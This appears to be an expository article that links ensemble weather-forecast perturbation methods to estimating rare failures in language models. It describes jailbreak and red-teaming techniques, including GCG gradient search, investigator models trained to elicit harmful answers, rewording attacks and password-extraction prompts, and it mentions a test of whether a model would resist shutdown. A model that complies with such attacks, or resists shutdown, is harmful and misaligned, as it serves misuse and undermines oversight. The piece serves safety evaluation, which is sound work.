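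The singular-vector and breeding-vector perturbations had very different distributions at the start but similar ones after 48 hours. Magnusson and Källén (2008) say in a conference summary of the same experiment, *Comparison between singular vectors and breeding vectors as initial perturbations*, that the two techniques generally gave very similar results.

Buehner and Mahidjiba (2010) found something similar when they replaced the perturbations from the Canadian weather service's ensemble Kalman filter with singular vectors. They tested both versions over two months in summer and two in winter. The filter's perturbations had a small but statistically significant advantage in the tropics and at some forecast ranges in the summer hemisphere. The winter hemisphere showed almost no difference. In the tropics, singular vectors did little better than no initial perturbations.

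### Two kinds of random perturbation

"Random perturbation" can mean two different things in these studies. To make **random noise**, Magnusson drew a separate number between −1 and 1 for each grid point, then multiplied it by the estimated analysis error at that point and by an overall scaling factor. To make a **random field**, Magnusson took the difference between analyses from two randomly chosen past dates and scaled it.

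The difference matters because wind and pressure are closely related in the atmosphere. Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences roughly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air. Noise upsets this balance because it changes wind and pressure independently. Most such disturbances turn into motions resembling gravity waves, which soon die out (Magnusson, Källén and Nycander, 2008, *Initial state perturbations in ensemble forecasting*).

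A random field, which is the difference between two past states, largely avoids this. Suppose wind u and pressure p are related by u = Lp, where L is linear. If two past states satisfy the relation, so does their difference, because u₁ − u₂ = L(p₁ − p₂). Magnusson (2015), in *Initial ensemble perturbations*, therefore recommends random fields as a benchmark. They preserve linear balances but contain no information about today's weather and are not selected for growth. Comparing fast-growing perturbations with random fields comes closer to testing growth alone than comparing them with noise, which tests realism and growth together.

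In *Comparison of initial perturbation methods using the MVL diagram*, Primo Ramos (2010) compared how quickly the different types of perturbation grow, using 20-member forecasts that Magnusson had run with ECMWF's model for the first half of January 2005. Singular vectors grew fastest at first, but after about three days the growth rates of all the methods had converged. Noise began with less spatial structure than the other perturbations and took about five days to catch up.

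Faster early growth did not produce a better ensemble. Magnusson's *Initial perturbations for ensemble forecasting* describes a test of 90 cases, with 20 members each, in ECMWF's model. The test compared random fields with singular vectors and with the ensemble transform, the method that replaced simple breeding at NCEP. For the first two or three days, random fields scored significantly better on most of the quantities evaluated. From day three to day eight, the methods differed very little. Magnusson, Nycander and Källén published the results in 2009 in *Flow-dependent versus flow-independent initial perturbations for ensemble prediction*.

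Random fields, which are scaled differences between randomly chosen realistic atmospheric states, matched or beat two methods designed to find growing errors. They required no adjoint and no search, because differences between realistic states already contain patterns that the atmosphere can amplify. A tester could make the equivalent for a language model by scaling the difference between the activations from two randomly chosen real prompts. Adding a random vector to the activations is more like adding noise to the weather model, and a growth-based method could beat random vectors without beating scaled differences between real activations.

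However, average scores barely reflect how well a method predicts very rare events. An outcome that occurs at a given place once in 1,000 days has only about a 9% chance of appearing there in 90 independent cases. A method could be better at finding such outcomes without improving its average score.

### Correct spread, wrong probabilities

An ensemble can have the right overall spread and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose the initial errors lie along 28 independent directions, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1. By day two, errors in one direction have tripled and those in the other 27 are unchanged. The error variance is 9 in the fast direction and 27 in the others combined, which makes 36 in total, and the typical overall error is the square root of this, 6.

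A forecaster who perturbs only the fast direction can enlarge the perturbations until the ensemble's spread is also 6. But all of that spread is then in one direction, where the standard deviation should be only 3.

| Outcome on day two | True probability | Probability from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 6 in the fast direction | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Error above 2 in a particular slow direction | 2.3% | 0% |

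The ensemble overestimates the first risk sevenfold and misses the second completely. Weighting the members could correct the first estimate but not the second, because no member was perturbed in that direction. Bowler's experiment shows a milder form of the problem. All five ensembles had the correct spread at two days, but the truth still fell outside the singular-vector ensemble too often.

Choosing directions by growth alone is a mistake because it ignores how likely the initial errors are. An initial norm based on the real error statistics corrects for this, and Hamill and colleagues would expect singular vectors computed with it to perform about as well as perturbed observations. The singular vectors in their own experiment were computed with the energy norm instead.

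A few fast-growing perturbations can reveal a possible forecast failure, even if the fraction of ensemble members that fail is a poor estimate of its probability. ECMWF cites a 2001 study by Trevisan and colleagues that compared small ensembles with a large random one in a model of intermediate complexity. When a small singular-vector ensemble had little spread, the large ensemble reliably had little spread too. Small ensembles built from directions of long-term growth were much less reliable indicators. ECMWF also cites a 1993 case in which singular vectors captured a major change to a blocked weather pattern, where a stationary high-pressure system diverts passing storms, but random perturbations were inadequate.

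### What ECMWF does now

ECMWF still combines singular vectors with perturbed analyses. According to *Ensemble Forecasts Initial Perturbation* (Lang, 2024), forecasters start with ECMWF's best analysis, add the difference between one perturbed analysis and the average of all 50, and then add the singular-vector perturbation. The system that began running on 12 May 2026 builds that perturbation from 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each of up to six tropical areas.

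ECMWF also represents errors in the forecast model separately, as Hamill and colleagues recommended. Since November 2024, it has randomly varied 27 uncertain elements in how the model treats processes such as clouds, convection and radiation. The initial perturbations therefore do not have to account for all the uncertainty.

The May 2026 upgrade left the singular-vector method unchanged but corrected a problem with the other component, the perturbed analyses. These use observations that are six hours older than those in the best analysis, so moving them onto the best analysis improves the forecasts. But this step sometimes produced unrealistic storms at ECMWF's newer, finer resolution. *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tropical Cyclone Freddy in February 2023, when about a third of the 50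 members began with a badly deformed cyclone, some with two centers. The deformations disappeared within the first day of the forecast.

The solution is to shift only patterns larger than about 250 kilometers in each perturbed analysis and leave smaller ones unchanged. None of the 50 ensemble members for Freddy then had a major deformation. But the overall probability scores hardly changed, with improvements of less than 0.5% in the summer test. An ensemble can score well even when many of its members are physically implausible in some region. A tester who needs realistic failures would have to inspect individual cases as well as average scores.

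### AI weather ensembles

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather analyses instead of solving the equations of physics. The first ones produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize its squared error. If a storm could go either north or south, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a blurred average of the two. Forecasts from such a model therefore tend to be too smooth, and an ensemble of them can have too little variety.

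One solution is to train the model to produce spread directly. ECMWF (2026) began running version 2 of its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on the same day as the upgrade to its physics-based system. Lang, Alexe and colleagues describe the approach behind the first version in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). The network receives different random numbers for each member, and training minimizes a score that is approximately

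average distance from each member to the truth − ½ × average distance between two members.

If the true temperature is 10 degrees and two members predict 8 and 12, the score is 2 − ½ × 4 = 0. If both predict 12, it is 2. The second term penalizes members for all giving the same answer, while the first keeps them from spreading too far. The network learns from past weather how much variety to produce, without anyone specifying which directions grow.

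GenCast, from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar result by a different method. It starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible next state of the weather, given the two preceding states. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found that GenCast was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range.

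Breeding has also come back into use, because AI models need little enough computation to be run thousands of times. In *Huge Ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) made 7,424-member forecasts for each day of summer 2023. They trained 29 versions of a neural network and ran each from 256 initial states perturbed with bred vectors. The different networks represent uncertainty about the model, and the bred vectors represent uncertainty about the initial state. An ensemble of this size can include outcomes that 50 forecasts would probably miss, though its probabilities still depend on how realistic the perturbations and networks are.

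A learned model can make accurate forecasts without amplifying small errors as the atmosphere does. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested whether errors grow in the AI model Pangu-Weather as they do in physics-based models. Very small initial errors grow rapidly at first in physics-based models, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, but Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this growth. When initial errors were as large as those in present-day analyses, its error growth broadly matched that of physics-based models, with some deficiencies.

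Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather larger local disturbances that did not resemble its training data. The model produced realistic mid-latitude cyclones from a disturbance to the jet stream, and hurricanes when the initial low-pressure system was strong enough. Its response is therefore more trustworthy for sizable perturbations than for the tiny ones that a Jacobian describes. Forecasters who compute singular vectors from a learned model need to check them against physics-based forecasts. A tester who perturbs a language model directly does not have this problem, because the model is the system whose failures matter. The problem would arise if the tester computed the directions in one model and used them to predict failures in another.

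## How many rare failures does random sampling find?

Random sampling is the simplest way to stress-test a language model. The tester draws prompts from a distribution, such as past user queries or the output of a prompt-writing model, samples the tested model's answers, and counts the failures. How well this works depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

### What a clean test rules out

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 300,000 times a day.

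The next table shows what to expect when the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Samples | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 320% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 10% |

If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 samples on average, a test with 10,000 samples misses it about 90% of the time. The typical error in the estimated failure rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is 1/√(np), where n is the number of samples and p is the true rate. Reducing that error to 10% takes about ten million samples, and being 95% sure of coming within 10% takes about 38 million.

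It also matters how the tester divides the samples between prompts. With m random prompts and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk),

where p is now the elicitation probability of a random prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. For a fixed total number of answers, the estimate is therefore most precise when every answer comes from a new prompt. For the earlier model A, which always fails on one prompt in 10,000, sending 10,000 different prompts gives a 63% chance of seeing the failure. With 100 prompts and 100 answers to each, the chance is 1%.

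Sampling a prompt repeatedly is still the direct way to learn how dangerous it is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging prompts by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends ten or more answers per prompt, which gave 98% reliability. Ten answers are enough to identify prompts that fail often, but ten safe answers in a row rule out only elicitation probabilities above about 26%.

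### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues gave their 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model at temperature 1, which comes to more than three million answers per model. The table compares the results with those from a single answer at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
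|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A short test can also rank models differently from a long one. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

A request counts in the last column even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, and someone who sent such a request once would almost certainly get a safe answer. The column therefore does not show that Llama-3.1-8B is unsafe three-quarters of the time. The harmful answers can also be fairly mild. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's answer included a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, followed by general steps "for educational purposes." The judge scored this answer 0.75, just enough to count as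 harmful.

Mistakes by the judge matter more as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request that always gets safe answers still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. False alarms seem to have been rarer than this, since 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B got no flag. If the judge raised false alarms equally often on every model, these could account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. That limit is rough, because one model's refusals may be harder to classify than another's.

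*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that the judge's false alarms disproportionately inflate the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack on language models that tries many variations of a prompt until one succeeds. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects its success rates for false alarms. The correction lowered the rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still exposed far more failures than sampling a single answer did. One reason is that most successful runs contained several harmful answers, and the judge is unlikely to be wrong about all of them.

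For very rare failures, a person should read the flagged answers, because most of the flags can be false. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags are false. There are few enough flagged answers for a person to read. This doesn't catch harmful answers that the judge misses, because nobody can read the millions of unflagged answers.

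### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

Rewording a request is another kind of random perturbation. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of the requests, and the elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.0015 for a version with the word "belittle". For Qwen2.5-7B, a version with the word "degrade" raised the estimate from zero to 0.14.

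These figures are again for the worst of 25 rewordings, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is usually too high. If all 25 rewordings were equally dangerous and each estimate was typically off by a factor of three in either direction, the highest estimate would typically be almost nine times too high. Noise is a concern here because the estimates came from importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and then corrects for the difference.

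Angell and colleagues checked for this bias by sampling directly from the original model. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
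| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The direct samples did not affect which rewordings were chosen, so selection bias cannot explain the difference. In a second comparison, with 200 direct samples per rewording, the measured rates agreed well with the estimates. Neither check can confirm the very small estimates, because no practical amount of direct sampling could distinguish 5 in a trillion from 1 in a billion.

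Some of the difference may come from changes in meaning. Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of their examples are noticeably milder. In one, a question about how to beat up a neighbor without leaving fingerprints became a question about how to "physically confront" the neighbor and avoid detection. A model could reasonably answer the second question more often.

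Testers can catch more rare failures by spreading samples over several wordings. One rewording of the question about xenophobic attitudes raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of failure from 0.0002 to 0.45. A hundred answers to the original question would expose the failure only 2% of the time, while four answers to each of the 25 rewordings would expose it at least 91% of the time, even if the tester didn't know in advance which rewording was dangerous.

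Measured probabilities can also help predict results for untested prompts. Angell and colleagues randomly divided the 7,725 rewordings into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If a fraction F(τ) of the test prompts have elicitation probabilities no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is about 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close to the results in the deployment set. This was a fairly easy test, since rewordings of the same request could land in both sets. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest value in the test set, so it cannot predict a prompt worse than all those tested.

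### Forecasting prompts worse than any in the test

Jones and colleagues developed a method for predicting such prompts. It uses elicitation probabilities, which are informative even when every sampled answer is safe. Two prompts with probabilities of 0.001 and one in a billion will both probably pass a short test, but the first is much closer to failing. If the highest probabilities rise steadily as the tester tries more prompts, the tester can extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

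The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the fraction of all prompts that score at least as high as i/m.
3. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts with scores above ψ. Fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten points by least squares.
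4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line reaches 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The score can take any value, so the line never produces a probability above 1. The straight-line fit is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. If that form is the Gumbel distribution, the method assumes that log S is approximately a straight line at high scores.

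Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel form by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power increases. Trying more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method has to rest on the accuracy of its forecasts.

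A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These correspond to the worst of 100 and the worst of 1,000 prompts. This tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −log p by a third, and the straight line implies that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its remaining value.

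| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

No test prompt comes close to failing regularly, but the worst of a million prompts is forecast to fail about one time in 15.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

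The line-fitting method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were useful, but some were badly wrong, and a tester has no direct way to tell which. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The line-fitting method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

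Jones and colleagues also forecast the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, even though few or no prompts in the test set exceeded it. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error. Much of the error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test set, which is unsurprising because the method uses only ten of them.

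They forecast the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure) by simulation. For each simulated prompt, they drew an elicitation probability from the test results or, for the most dangerous prompts, from the fitted line. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk for up to 500,000, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The aggregate risk could be high even when no individual prompt had a high elicitation probability.

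### Fixed sentences as a stand-in for harm

In most of these misuse experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, such as a fixed statement of how to make chlorine gas, or a key word within that sentence. It did not cover harmful answers in general. The tester can compute the probability of a given sentence exactly from the model's next-word probabilities, without sampling, even if it is a trillionth. But with 100 sampled answers, the smallest measurable probability above zero is 0.01.

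The disadvantage is that the same instructions in slightly different words don't count, so the probability of one harmful sentence is lower than the probability of a harmful answer, often by a large and unknown factor. The forecasts are useful only if the two probabilities grow in similar ways as the number of prompts increases.

Jones and colleagues checked this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 10,000 prompts and usually sampled 100 answers to each, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a key word anywhere. The highest probabilities often followed a straight line too, though not for every substance. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in the test set was the worst overall. When the true maximum was above 0.5 but no test prompt had reached that level,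 the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than the main one because the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples. That left less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. A key word is also only a rough sign of harm, because it can appear in a refusal.

In a separate test of harmful choices in ordinary use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under system prompts that assigned it roles in fields such as sales or medicine. One question asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. The advantage was smaller (0.14 compared with 0.18) when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a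 forecast matters most. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in a realistic task.

The forecasts all extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion queries would have to extrapolate over six. The test prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how prompts vary within a dataset more than the spread of a model's answers in a given situation. A line fitted to one prompt-writer's output may therefore not apply to another's.

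Researchers can also extrapolate over the number of answers instead of the number of prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that uses 100 samples to predict how often an attack will succeed within 1,000 tries. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Like the straight line, the curve can be wrong where there are no data.

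### When the forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically where the line-fitting method's errors come from. They found that it usually overestimates risk, even when the true tail (the highest-scoring part of the distribution) is exactly the straight line the method assumes.

One reason is that the highest score in a sample is, on average, more extreme than its rank suggests. On the method's logarithmic scale, the top score in a sample of 1,000 prompts is on average where a one-in-1,800 score should be, while the tenth-highest is close to where it should be. The line through these points is therefore too steep, and the error grows as the line is extended further. When the method forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 100,000, its average forecast score matches the true average maximum for about 460,000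 prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the size of this bias in a million simulated tests. The bias also fits the finding that the forecasts for Claude were too low only 34% of the time.

This bias at least errs towards caution, but other errors depend on the shape of the tail. If high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast tends to be too low, and if they become rare faster, too high. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at four quantities, including answer length and toxicity, in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The shapes of the tails varied widely between quantities and sample sizes, so no single correction would work for all of them.

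The most serious errors arise when a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. Let ε be the fraction of such prompts, m the size of the test set and N the number of prompts in deployment. The chance that the test set contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one is approximately

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one prompt in 20,000 is of the dangerous kind, the test has 1,000 prompts and the deployment has 100,000, there is a 94% chance that the test contains no dangerous prompts and the deployment contains at least one. The ten highest scores in the test then all come from ordinary prompts, so the line fitted to them gives no information about the dangerous kind.

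Schwarzer and Niekum tested this situation with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model given a secret password in its system prompt and told never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, but 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimized ones, while the 891 deployment prompts contained about three on average. Forecasts of the highest probability of a leak were typically off by a factor of almost 60.

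They then trained the model to make its own failures easier to forecast, which reduced the typical error to a factor of less than 2. With the larger Qwen3-8B, which they trained just three times, the error fell only from a factor of about 12 to about 9. The simplest version of the training often made failures predictable by making them more likely, so Schwarzer and Niekum had to block changes that increased the risk. Because they designed the mixture of prompts to defeat the forecast, the experiment shows how the forecast can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

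### What random sampling does well

Random sampling needs many samples to find rare failures, but the fraction of samples that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for the distribution sampled, apart from errors by the judge. This holds whatever causes the failures. The forecasts above lose this guarantee once they extrapolate beyond the data.

Random sampling also works without access to the model's weights or activations, so an outside tester can do it through the same interface as any user. The tester needs a judge that can detect the failure, but doesn't need a theory of which prompts, circumstances or internal mechanisms produce it. If someone later thinks of a new kind of failure, the tester can run a new judge on the stored answers to estimate how often it occurs, without further sampling.

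Researchers also use random sampling to check faster methods, as Angell and colleagues did with their 10,000 answers per request. Pernice and Aranguri sampled 100,000 answers from Qwen 3 4B to each of 200 harmful prompts, 20 million in all, to test a faster way of predicting which prompts the model would sometimes obey.

A failure rate estimated by random sampling applies only to the distribution that was sampled. A sample of real queries gives a failure rate for real use, at least until users change their behavior. A sample from a prompt-writing model gives a rate for that model's prompts. When a tester adds random vectors to a model's activations, the sample gives an unbiased failure rate for those vectors, but not for real use, because users don't send vectors.

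## What does adversarial search find that random sampling misses?

Random sampling picks each prompt independently of earlier results. Adversarial search uses the model's responses to decide what to try next, so it can find failures that would take random sampling millions of attempts.

### Four ways to choose the next prompt

Gradient search requires the model's weights. The tester picks a score that varies smoothly, usually the log-probability that the answer begins with a particular compliant phrase. Each word of the prompt enters the network as a vector, and the tester computes the gradient g of the score with respect to that vector. Replacing a word with vector e by one with vector e′ should change the score by about g · (e′ − e). This linear estimate is often wrong because word vectors lie far apart, so the algorithm uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on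 each shortlisted prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023.

A second language model can also run the search through an ordinary chat interface. It reads the target model's reply and the judge's score, then revises the prompt. For agents that operate a computer, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that 69% to 86% of successes came only after such revisions.

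Evolutionary search needs only a score for each prompt. It keeps a collection of prompts, makes changed copies of some, and retains the copies that score well.

Reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the prompts, which researchers often call an investigator. The investigator writes a group of prompts, the target answers them and the judge scores the answers. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the prompts whose answers scored above the group's average. This takes many queries, but a trained investigator can write prompts for new goals without starting again.

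Adversarial search needs feedback that shows progress before the first failure. If each of 16 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the target behavior, there is a 99.8% chance that all 16 score zero and the investigator learns nothing from them. In 2025 the nonprofit lab Transluce introduced the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a written criterion. Transluce also trained investigators to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviors in Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek models, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

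A standard way to construct a lower bound starts from examples of bad answers. The chance that a model misbehaves is at least the chance that it gives one particular bad answer. More generally, if q is any distribution that contains only bad answers, then

log p(x) ≥ average, over answers o drawn from q, of [log P(o | x) − log q(o)],

where p(x) is the elicitation probability and P(o | x) is the probability that the model gives answer o to prompt x. The tester can compute the right-hand side without waiting for a failure, so a search can tell which of two apparently safe prompts is closer to failing.

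### How much does feedback help?

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an investigator model to write prompts that make a target model give a chosen answer. Because collecting answers to given prompts is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given answer, they first record the target's answers to ordinary prompts and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. After this stage, the investigator's prompts are on the right topic but often fail to produce the answer. In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same answer, and they train it to favor those that make the answer more probable.

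Some behaviors, such as endorsing a common misconception, have no fixed wording. For these, one model writes an answer that would count as the behavior, and a second model finds a prompt to elicit that answer. Finding a prompt directly from a description of the behavior worked much worse.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. An attempt at a behavior counts as a success if the best of 25 prompts produces it.

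| Behavior | First stage only | After training with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 42% | 98% |
| Endorsing misconceptions | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Showing signs of a psychological disorder | 75.5% | 80.7% |

Feedback made a large difference for requests that the model usually refuses but little for misconceptions, which 25 prompts from the first stage usually elicited anyway. Pooling prompts from three differently trained investigators, 75 in all, raised the rate for misconceptions to 93%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that different strategies work for different misconceptions. But tripling the number of attempts would probably have helped even without new strategies, so a fair comparison would also allow the first-stage model 75 prompts.

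*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two investigators based on the small model Qwen3-4B, one trained and the other given instructions but no feedback. The study tested them on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. In three separate tasks, the investigators tried to make each model abandon a correct answer when the user objects, ignore a preference the user had stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), or produce harmful text. The table shows the percentage of test cases that succeeded, averaged over the five models.

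| Source of the prompts | Abandons correct answer | Ignores preference | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Training took a few thousand queries to the target model. The investigator did far better than the untrained model on all three tasks, but the existing benchmark did better than the investigator on the ignored-preferences task. The benchmark's advantage came from the three smaller models. On the two larger Qwen models, the benchmark succeeded only 5% of the time, while the two-message investigator succeeded 13% and 16% of the time. Prompts that people wrote to expose known weaknesses can therefore outperform a search until newer models no longer have those weaknesses.

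A search should also beat plain resampling that uses the same amount of compute. *BLOOM-WILT* makes this comparison using Bloom, Anthropic's automated testing system, in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the conversation. Each method tried to get Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm, and all but the single attempt had the same amount of compute. The scores are the judge's average rating of how strongly the behavior appeared, not failure rates.

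| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One attempt per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of several attempts | 51.0% |
| Adding words to the user's message (BEAST) | 31.7% |
| Adding, inserting and deleting words (FLRT) | 33.5% |
| Rewriting the message after each conversation | 66.2% |
| Reweighting the target's answers | 99.5% |

Both methods that edited individual words did worse than trying again and keeping the best attempt. Rewriting did better, and reweighting did best, though reweighting changes how the software samples the target model's answers instead of what the user says. At each word, it combines the model's ordinary probabilities with its probabilities when told to show the behavior, and it excludes words whose ordinary probability is too low. The model could have given the resulting answers without these changes, but the method does not measure how often it would.

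Combining rewriting with reweighting beat the standard Bloom system in 30 of the 32 pairings of four models and eight behaviors. The models were small, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

### More prompts or more answers?

The best way to estimate a failure rate is to take only one answer from each prompt. A search for failures may need more answers per prompt, because it may turn a prompt that almost never causes a failure into one that occasionally does, and a single answer would probably miss that failure. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* studies how to divide a computing budget between improving the prompt and sampling more answers.

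The study ran five search methods against four models on 100 harmful requests. One step of prompt improvement took as much computing as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the method. Even so, researchers commonly run hundreds of steps and then sample a single answer. With standard settings, sampling that answer uses less than 0.01% of GCG's computing.

The next table gives the results for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. The compute figures count each GCG step as 92 sampled answers, the conversion used in the study.

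| Improvement steps | Answers sampled | Requests with a harmful answer | Approximate cost, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46% | 50 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 65% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 22% | 460 |
| 5 | 50 | 46% | 510 |
| 250 | 1 | 37% | 23,000 |
| 250 | 50 | 79% | 23,050 |

Adversarial search found failures that random sampling missed. Sampling 50 answers after 250 search steps gave a success rate of 79%, while 1,000 answers to the unchanged requests reached only 65%. With just one answer after the search, the success rate was 37%, and sampling the other 49 added only 0.2% to the compute. Fifty answers to the unchanged request exposed more failures than the search followed by one answer, using about 1/460 of the compute.

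Across the experiments, sampling more answers cut the compute needed for a given result by up to a factor of 100, or raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same compute. Sampling about 100 to 200 answers after a shorter search matched the usual single-answer results with the least compute. For more harmful results, the best number was close to 500, the most tested, so the true optimum may be higher. Sampling all the answers at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

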